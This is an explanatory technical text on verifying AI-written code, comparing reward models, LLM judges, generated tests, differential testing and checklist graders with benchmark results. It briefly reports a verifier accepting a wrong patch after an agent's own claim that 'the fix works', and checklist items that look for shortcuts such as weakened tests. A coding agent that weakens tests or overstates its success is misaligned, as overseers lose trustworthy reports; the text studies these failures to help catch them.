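Probability theory explains much of this. A verifier trained on one right attempt for every eight wrong ones gives scores that are too low if right and wrong attempts are equally common in use. Its odds should be eight times as high, so a score of 0.50 should be about 0.89. This correction raises every score but keeps their order, so it would not change the AUC. A developer who knows the solver's success rate can therefore correct this error after training. The explanation is incomplete, because a 1 : 1 training ratio is closest to this solver's success rate of 52% but gave worse calibration than 2 : 1.

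The pooled AUC reached 0.81 in some of these experiments, but the final SWE-RM's pooled AUC was 0.748 to 0.783, depending on the solver. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, two earlier verifiers nearly matched SWE-RM's AUC but had calibration errors of 0.124 and 0.223, compared with 0.051 for SWE-RM.

A longer context window, which fits longer attempts, also helped SWE-RM choose among them. The stronger solver, Qwen3-Coder-Max, resolved 67.0% of tasks with a single attempt. When SWE-RM chose among 32 attempts, that rose to 67.4% with a 32,000-token window and 74.4% with a 256,000-token window. As a training reward, SWE-RM's score worked best when combined with test results. The model trained with both reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone.

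### Judges that reason at length

*CodeJudgeBench* tests whether prompted models can choose the correct answer from two candidates for a contest problem. Its 5,352 pairs cover writing programs, repairing them and predicting the output for a test input. The wrong answers come from strong 2025 models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, so many of the errors are subtle. Each judge sees every pair in both orders and cannot declare a tie. The general-purpose judges write their own solution first, then compare both candidates with it.

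| Judge | Reasons at length | Programs | Repairs | Test outputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | yes | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| Self-Taught-70B | no | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 56.4 |
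| AceCodeRM-32B | no | 57.8 | 51.5 | 56.6 | 55.3 |

All nine judges without long reasoning averaged below 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, while all 17 with it averaged above 62%. The reasoning models are mostly newer and better at programming, which accounts for some of the gap. Model size doesn't explain it, since Qwen3-8B beat judges with 70 billion parameters. Long reasoning lets a model trace a program on particular inputs.

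Special training for judging did not always help. RM-R1-32B, a reasoning model further trained as a judge, averaged 62.6%, while the model it started from averaged 67.7%. The benchmark paper suggests that RM-R1-32B's training data may have had too little code.

Judges still struggled to spot errors by strong solvers. In a harder test with five attempts per problem, the judge had to prefer a correct program to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 82% of cases when judging Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs, but in only 42% when judging its own. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 44% on Gemini's programs, so a model's tendency to overlook its own mistakes does not fully explain Gemini's low score.

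The solver's strength may also help explain why AceCodeRM's results vary. Its 7-billion-parameter version got 82.5% of Paul and colleagues' pairs right but 54.0% of the program pairs here. CodeScaler and the Themis models were not among the 26 judges, so their results elsewhere may not hold for errors this subtle. The newest judges compared are from mid-2025, and the reasoning models of late 2026 probably do better.

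Liang and colleagues found that descriptions helped Code-Rev. The effect here is in the same direction but small. Twelve judges averaged 71.4% when they saw the solver's full response, 70.3% when they saw only the code, and 69.3% when the comments were also removed.

### When right and wrong programs get the same mark

The 2024 claim that right and wrong code get similar scores is literally true of judges that write a mark from 1 to 5. In *CodeJudgeBench*, ten reasoning models marked programs one at a time and gave the right and the wrong program the same mark in 37–60% of the pairs, depending on the model.

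A model that gives two programs the same mark may still be able to tell which is correct when it compares them directly. QwQ-32B gave the correct program the higher mark in 46.1% of pairs and the lower mark in 7.3%, and tied the other 46.6%. When the marks differed, they favored the correct program 86% of the time. With ties broken at random, the model would choose correctly in 69% of all pairs, compared with 77% when it saw both programs together. Much of the apparent weakness of separate marks therefore comes from the coarse scale, although direct comparison is still more accurate.

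Paul and colleagues found the same problem with reward models that write out their scores. One such model with 14 billion parameters got only 56.8% of the correctness pairs right, far below scalar models of similar size. Averaging the possible marks, weighted by their probabilities, can avoid most ties. Suppose a judge gives the right program a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and the wrong one a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. The most probable mark is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. After long reasoning, the judge may put almost all the probability on one mark, so a developer would need to average the marks from several separate checks instead.

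### Ranking several programs together

Instead of comparing two programs at a time, a judge can read several candidates in one prompt and rank them. Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment*, trained models to do this with four of their own programs. They kept only groups with both right and wrong programs, and used reinforcement learning with this reward:

$$R = \frac{\text{right–wrong pairs in the correct order}}{\text{all right–wrong pairs in the group}}$$

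If the model ranks the four programs as right, wrong, right, wrong, three of the four pairs of a right and a wrong program are in the correct order, so the reward is 0.75. Because a ranking has no ties, the reward equals the AUC within the group.

The table shows results on 131 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Each model, including the trained one in the last column, judged its own programs.

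| Model | One attempt | Best of 4, untrained judge | Best of 4, trained judge | Best of 4, trained judge and solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 65.4 | 68.7 | 70.4 | 72.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.7 | 65.2 | 68.6 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 45.8 | 55.0 | 58.8 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 41.1 | 43.1 | 45.2 | 47.1 |

Better judging alone added 1.7 to 3.8 percentage points. The low end is close to the noise, since Jiao and colleagues list single-attempt results of both 45.8% and 47.0% for the same untrained Qwen3-4B-Thinking solver in different rows. But all four models improved, which makes the gain more credible than any one figure would.

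The training also made the models better at writing programs, although it never rewarded them for writing a correct one. A single attempt by the trained Qwen3-30B-Thinking succeeded 68.5% of the time, about as often as the program the untrained model chose from four. When Jiao and colleagues instead trained this model to imitate a stronger model's rankings, it got better at judging programs but not at writing them.

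### A fast score, a reasoned verdict or a comparison

A scalar reward model scores each program in one pass, without generating text. CodeScaler took about 0.31 seconds to score eight candidates on one GPU. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) points out that its scores also cannot depend on the order of the candidates.

Having a prompted judge score each answer separately shares this advantage, which is why *DevBench* (2026) uses separate scores instead of comparisons. The judge's scores for relevance and helpfulness had a rank correlation of 0.81 with human scores, but these two qualities do not measure whether a program is correct.

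Side-by-side comparison is more sensitive to the order of the candidates. In *CodeJudgeBench*, swapping the two candidates changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. If a judge is right 80% of the time when the correct program comes first and 66% when it comes second, its choice depends on the order in at least 14% of the pairs. Comparisons can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

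| Method | Work for eight candidates | Accuracy | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 8 readings, no written text | 87–94% on Paul and colleagues' pairs for the best models, but near chance for AceCodeRM on *CodeJudgeBench* | None |
| Reasoned mark for each program | 8 written checks | Up to 86% when marks differ, but many ties | None |
| Reasoned comparison of every pair | 28 comparisons, or 56 in both orders | Up to 82% on *CodeJudgeBench* | Up to 14 points |
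| Joint ranking in groups of four | 2 rankings, then a comparison of the winners | 1.7–3.8 points more problems solved after training | Jiao and colleagues report no test |

For large numbers of candidates, or for rewards in training, a scalar score is usually the only practical choice. When a single decision matters more, a developer can use the scalar score to select three candidates and have a reasoning judge compare each pair in both orders. This takes six comparisons, instead of the 56 needed to compare all eight candidates. If the judge's choice changes with the order, the result doesn't favor either program, and the pair should go to another judge or a person. This procedure cannot recover a correct program that the scalar model left out, so the developer should first measure how often the model's top three include a correct program.

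## Running the code to tell solutions apart

A test consists of an input and the output that a correct program should give. A computer runs the program on the input and compares its output with the expected one, so nobody has to predict what the program will do by reading its code. For the earlier task of counting passing exam scores, one test could use the scores 40, 50 and 60 with a pass mark of 50 and an expected output of 2. The buggy version with `>` returns 1 and fails.

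The simplest score for a program $y$ is the number of tests it passes. With inputs $x_1, \dots, x_K$ and expected outputs $o_1, \dots, o_K$, the score is

$$S(y) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[\,y(x_j) = o_j\,]$$

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) uses this score to choose among candidates, using tests the model writes itself. This helps only if the tests' expected outputs are correct and their inputs make right and wrong programs behave differently.

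Tests can therefore also give right and wrong programs the same score. If the middle exam score were 55, both versions of the counting program would pass. Ten tests allow only eleven different scores, so any group of 26 candidates must contain ties.

### Two verifiers that each stopped near 43%

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared tests with a verifier that does not run the code, using the same patches (proposed code changes) for both. They built more than 8,100 software tasks and used some to train a 32-billion-parameter agent. With one attempt per issue, the agent resolved 34.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. With 26 attempts, at least one patch was correct for 64.4% of the issues.

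The execution-based check uses two kinds of tests. The first are regression tests, which already exist in the repository and show whether a patch breaks something that used to work. The second are ten new tests for the issue, which a separately trained model writes as a script after exploring the repository. A patch gets 0 if it passes fewer regression tests than the best patch. Otherwise, it gets one point for each new test it passes. The execution-free verifier, a model with 14 billion parameters, reads the agent's whole attempt and uses its own probability of answering YES as the score, as SWE-RM does.

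Choosing by tests resolved 43.7% of the issues and choosing by the model's score resolved 42.8%. Both rates soon levelled off as the number of attempts grew.

For most issues, fewer than 20% of the new tests separated the top-ranked right and wrong patches. Many tests passed on the original faulty code, so they did not reproduce the bug. Many others failed even on the correct patch, mainly because the tests themselves had bugs. Jain and colleagues define a separating test $t$ by comparing the wrong patches $P_i$ with the correct ones $P_c$:

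$$\text{Distinguish}(t) = \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_{p \in P_i} \text{Pass}(p,t) \neq \max_{p \in P_c} \text{Pass}(p,t)\Big]$$

If a correct patch passes a test but one of ten wrong patches also passes, this formula does not count the test as separating, even though the other nine wrong patches fail. Adding up the results of several such tests could still rank the correct patch first, so the 20% figure may understate how well a whole set of tests can identify correct patches.

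Some tests were misleading, meaning that a wrong patch passed them and every correct patch failed them. These tests were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the tests for some issues. When a correct and a wrong patch are otherwise tied, a single misleading test puts the wrong one ahead.

Jain and colleagues conclude that the execution-free verifier has a different weakness, its reliance on the agent's stated thoughts. When they trained a version that saw only the final patch, the patches it chose resolved 37.6% of the issues, down from 42.8% with the full record of the attempt. A version labelled by trajectory and thoughts reached 41.4%. They also show a wrong patch that the verifier accepted after giving the most attention to remarks such as "Great! The fix works."

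The size of this effect is uncertain. The 41.4% label could also refer to the record without the thoughts, in which case the thoughts accounted for only 1.4 points. The record also contains the results of commands the agent ran, which are legitimate evidence about a patch. The experiment shows that the verifier gained from information outside the patch, but not that all of it was superficial.

### Adding the two scores

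Because the two methods fail for different reasons, Jain and colleagues add them. If patch $k$ has test score $t_k$ and model score $m_k$, the combined score is

$$s_k = t_k + \text{Top}_n(m_k)$$

where $\text{Top}_n$ leaves the $n$ highest model scores unchanged and replaces the rest with $-\infty$, which removes those patches. Without the removal step, three patches might score as follows.

| Patch | Tests passed | Model's score | Total |
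|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.55 | 8.55 |
| B | 8 | 0.71 | 8.71 |
| C | 7 | 0.90 | 7.90 |

Patch B wins because the model's score, which is always between 0 and 1, breaks the tie between A and B but cannot make up for the test that C failed. If C is correct and the test was misleading, the combined score still picks the wrong patch.

The removal step gives some protection. Without it, a fourth patch that passed nine tests but had a model score of only 0.10 would win with 9.10. With $n = 2$, only B and C remain, and B wins.

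The next table shows how much each part contributed, with up to 26 attempts per issue.

| How the patch was chosen | Issues resolved (%) |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4 |
| Model's score alone | 42.8 |
| Tests alone | 43.7 |
| Model's score and regression tests | 47.4 |
| Combined score, with simpler generated tests | 48.8 |
| Combined score, without the removal step | 49.8 |
| Combined score | 51.0 |
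| Perfect choice | 64.4 |

More than half of the gain over the model's score came from regression tests already in the repository. The new tests added 3.6 percentage points. The simpler tests came from Agentless, an earlier system whose model writes tests without exploring the repository. The removal step added 1.2 points, or six of the 500 issues, which could be due to chance.

Extra tests may also be a better use of compute than extra patches. Starting from 16 patch attempts per issue, five more attempts raised the share of issues solved from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more runs of the test-writing model raised it to 49.3%. A test-writing run also usually takes less compute than a patch attempt.

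### Tests that reject correct patches

The tests in that study came from a 2025 model. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had much newer models write tests for 619 software issues, then ran the tests on 82,579 patches by coding agents. A set of tests accepted a patch only if the patch passed every test. The last column of the table shows how often a set rejected the faulty code and every wrong patch while accepting the reference patch and every correct one.

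| Test writer | Wrong patches rejected (%) | Correct patches accepted (%) | No mistakes on the issue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6 | 50.2 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9 | 66.8 | 7.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 80.2 | 40.6 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1 | 76.5 | 5.5 |

If half of all patches were correct, at least 81% of those that passed GPT-5.6-sol's tests would be correct, but half of the correct patches would fail them. Ranking patches by how many tests they pass is less strict than requiring them to pass every test, because a correct patch that fails one unnecessary test can still rank first.

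The last column makes the tests look worse than they are, because each issue has about 133 patches and misjudging one is enough for the whole issue to count as a failure. Lu and colleagues also removed issues that test-writing models consistently reproduced, so results on ordinary issues should be better.

In one issue, the web server Caddy failed to start when its `default_bind` setting listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's test failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference patch, as it should. But it did not check the order of the addresses, so it accepted a patch that the official tests reject for its ordering. It also required an error message for an empty setting, so it rejected a correct patch that did not produce one. Neither the order nor the empty setting appears in the issue's description, so even a careful human tester might have made the same choices.

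### Programs that pass incomplete tests

Established benchmarks also have gaps in their tests. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own private tests. 20% of the solutions to medium-difficulty problems and 40% of the solutions to hard ones failed LeetCode's tests.

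A benchmark with such gaps overstates how good a solver is. Gaps in tests also cause the labelling errors discussed earlier, which distort the evaluation and training of verifiers such as CodeScaler.

Adding more random tests helps less and less, because many of them catch the same wrong programs. Ma and colleagues describe this with an effective number of tests. If $n$ tests each expose an error with probability $\bar{p}$, and the average correlation between their results is $\bar{\rho}$, the chance that at least one test exposes the error is roughly

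$$1 - (1-\bar{p})^{\,n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

If each test has an average chance of $\bar{p} = 0.05$ of exposing an error, a hundred independent tests would expose it more than 99% of the time. With an average correlation of $\bar{\rho} = 0.05$ between tests, a hundred count as only about 17 independent ones and expose the error 58% of the time. A thousand correlated tests raise this to 63%, and the formula's limit is 64%. The formula is an approximation, since a generator that can produce a revealing input will eventually do so. But when a bug needs a very unusual input, that may take far more tests than is practical.

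Even when models were asked to write complete tests, in most cases the tests caught fewer than 60% of the wrong programs that people had submitted to contest sites. They caught every known wrong program for fewer than 10% of the contest problems. The models' own programs easily passed these tests, which suggests that a model overlooks the same cases when it writes a program and when it tests one.

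### Finding a revealing input and knowing the right output

A useful test needs an input that exposes a bug and a correct expected output. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, separately measured how well models produce each one. They gave models the descriptions of 142 contest problems and asked for five complete tests per problem. Each problem came with 5 to 19 wrong programs, plus reference programs that supplied the right output for any input.

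An input can expose a wrong program if the program's output differs from the reference output. The complete test, which pairs the input with an output predicted by the model, exposes the program only if that prediction matches the reference output. Suppose one input can expose programs a and b, and another can expose b and c. If the model predicts the right output only for the first input, the tests catch a and b but miss c.

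The inputs from Qwen3.5-9B could have exposed 24.1% of the wrong programs, but its complete tests exposed only 12.2%, about half as many, because the model could not produce the right outputs.

Training the model to write correct tests raised the share of tests with the right output from 28.6% to 47.0%. But the model had moved to easier inputs, so the share of wrong programs that the inputs could expose fell to 21.6%. When Liang, Gan and colleagues also rewarded inputs that could expose wrong programs and trained for longer, the inputs could expose 25.3% of those programs and the complete tests exposed 14.2%.

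Swapping inputs between models confirmed the role of difficulty. On the same inputs, a model trained with a reward for catching wrong programs predicted outputs slightly better than one trained without that reward. It had looked worse only because it chose harder inputs.

With stronger models, predicting the output may no longer be the main obstacle. A service labelled GPT-5.6-sol, whose identity the researchers could not confirm, wrote five inputs that could expose 40.2% of the wrong programs. Its complete tests, which included its predicted outputs, exposed 38.6%. Wrong predictions therefore caused few of the misses, while about 60% of the wrong programs were missed because none of the five inputs could expose them.

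### Searching for inputs on which two programs differ

When there are several candidates, a method can avoid predicting outputs by running the candidates against each other. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *$S^{\ast}$*, do this for contest problems:

1. A model writes some inputs, and the computer runs every candidate on them.
2. Candidates that give the same outputs go into the same group.
3. For each pair of groups, the model sees one program from each and writes new inputs on which the two should differ.
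4. The computer runs both programs on the new inputs. The model reads the outputs and chooses the better program, whose group gets a point.
5. The method returns a random program from the group with the most points.

The two versions of the counting program give different counts only if the input includes a score equal to the pass mark. With such an input, the model only has to decide which count is right, and this is much easier than finding a missing equals sign.

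The next table compares ways of choosing among eight candidates that had already gone through debugging on the problem's public tests. It shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems solved.

| Method | Qwen-Coder-7B | Qwen-Coder-32B | GPT-4o mini | QwQ-32B-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests only | 42.3 | 54.6 | 54.1 | 64.3 |
| Generated tests | 42.3 | 57.8 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| Model compares programs | 42.3 | 55.5 | 56.3 | 68.6 |
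| Separating inputs | 44.5 | 58.3 | 57.3 | 69.7 |

Separating inputs gave the best result for every solver, though the lead over the next best method was only 0.5 to 2.2 points and each experiment ran once. Li, Cao and colleagues report that generated tests did not help, averaging 53.1%, but their own four results average 55.3%, 1.5 points better than public tests alone.

*ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2026) extends the idea by checking the winning group again. In the paper's example, four programs are supposed to return the length of a string. For "Banana", a correct program returns 6, and so does a program that always returns 6. The other two return 5 and 4. The model compares the outputs in pairs and picks 6, which leaves two programs. The model is then asked whether these two are equivalent and suggests the input "Apple", for which they return 5 and 6. The computer runs both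 to confirm the difference, and the model picks 5.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, this method chose a correct program for 89–94% of the tasks that had both right and wrong candidates, depending on the solver. The judge, OpenAI's o1-mini, was far stronger than the solvers and could probably have solved most of the tasks itself. In a fairer test, o1-mini judged programs it had written itself, which raised its result on LiveCodeBench from 66.7% to 95.8%, again counting only tasks with both right and wrong candidates. The method queried the model about 26 times per HumanEval task. It works only for programs that always give the same output for the same input.

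*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to find inputs on which two programs give different outputs. The model can run both programs while it searches. During training it gets a reward of 1 for a valid input on which they differ, 0 for a valid input on which they agree, and −1 for an invalid input. After the search, the most common output among the candidates on each input counts as right. The table shows the percentage of contest problems solved when each method chose among 64 programs written by a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

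| Method | USACO | LiveCodeBench | OJBench | ICPC-Eval | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 62.8 | 66.2 | 28.9 | 16.6 | 33.2 |
| General-purpose reward model | 61.9 | 68.0 | 29.3 | 13.6 | 32.8 |
| Model-written tests with outputs (CodeT) | 69.8 | 70.5 | 32.1 | 21.3 | 40.1 |
| Vote on random inputs | 70.2 | 70.4 | 34.1 | 22.2 | 40.1 |
| Vote on searched inputs | 74.5 | 73.7 | 34.9 | 25.8 | 46.4 |

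Searching for inputs worked best on all five sets, but random inputs gave more than half of the gain on every set. Random inputs also take much less compute, because both methods used 512 inputs per problem and each searched input required a separate run of the 30-billion-parameter model. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (Ouyang and Chen, 2026) avoids model calls at this stage. It uses fuzzing, which changes inputs automatically to reach new parts of the code, and then groups the programs by behaviour.

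If most candidates share a mistake, voting selects the wrong output, even with better inputs. When Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen replaced the model's choice between outputs with a preference for the largest group, their success rate on HumanEval fell by 24.6 points. A strong judge is safer than a vote unless the solver is usually right.

Separating inputs can also expose errors that a benchmark's tests miss. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a program must repeatedly remove two neighbouring numbers from a list and maximise the total of their differences. For the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, two programs that had passed all the benchmark's tests returned 159 and 167. The right answer is 159, obtained by removing 98 and 77, then 86 and 25, then 2 and 79, which are neighbours by then. The program that returned 167 had in effect paired numbers that never become neighbours.

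### Checklists for when running code is costly

To run tests on a large project, someone has to install the right versions of all the software it depends on. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, replace the tests with a checklist, or rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first inspects the repository and writes the items, which cover the size of the change, the requirements of the issue, shortcuts such as weakened tests, and behaviour when the program runs. Each item has a weight $w_i$ of 1, 2 or 3. GPT-5 then reads each patch and marks every item as met ($s_i = 1$) or not met ($s_i = 0$), without running anything. The patch's score is

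$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A checklist for the counting program might give weight 3 to including scores equal to the pass mark, 2 to keeping the function's name and arguments, 2 to leaving other functions alone, and 1 to handling an empty list. The version with `>` fails only the first item, so it scores 5/8, or about 0.63. That item directs the grader to the `>`, which causes the error.

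The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved when each method chose among 16 patches.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Tests by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5 scores the patch directly | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Checklist | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

The checklist did better than generated tests, even though those tests ran the code. But Raghavendra and colleagues did not compare the checklist with a combination of tests and a model's score, which was clearly the best method in Jain and colleagues' study. The checklist's AUC of 0.886 was pooled over all issues, so it may partly reflect differences between easy and hard issues.

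Some patches that passed the official tests got low checklist scores. GPT-5 reviewed a sample of these low scores and judged 54% of them useful, for instance because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual case. It judged the other 46% not useful, often because the checklist required one particular fix. GPT-5 had also done the grading, so a human review might give a different split.

Another way to avoid running code is to have a model predict the result. The verifier in *SWE-World* (2026) writes a predicted test report before it scores a patch. Using it to choose among eight attempts raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved from 55.0% to 68.2%. Jain and colleagues' execution-free verifier reached 59.4% on attempts by the same agent.

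### An order of checks

Checks that take little compute and give certain results should come first, so that the model judges only what those checks can't settle. Programs written by a model should run in a sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the computer.

1. **Parse the program.** This takes almost no time and removes code that cannot run, such as the programs with stray brackets that Qwen2.5-72B often accepted.

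2. **Run the known tests.** These are the examples in the task and the project's regression tests. A failure is strong evidence against a program, unless the task deliberately changes the behaviour that the test checks. For tests written by a model, it is better to count passes than to reject a program for one failure.

3. **Look for separating inputs.** Random inputs are a cheap start, and a model can search for better ones if the remaining programs still agree. When two outputs differ, a person or a strong model should decide which is right from the task's description. Someone with only one program can ask a different model to write a second one and compare the two.

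4. **Use a model's score for the programs that are still tied.** A checklist based on the repository can serve here too, and it can replace the second and third checks where the code is too costly to run. If all the remaining programs share a mistake, no ranking will reveal it, so a program that matters needs a human review even when it comes first.
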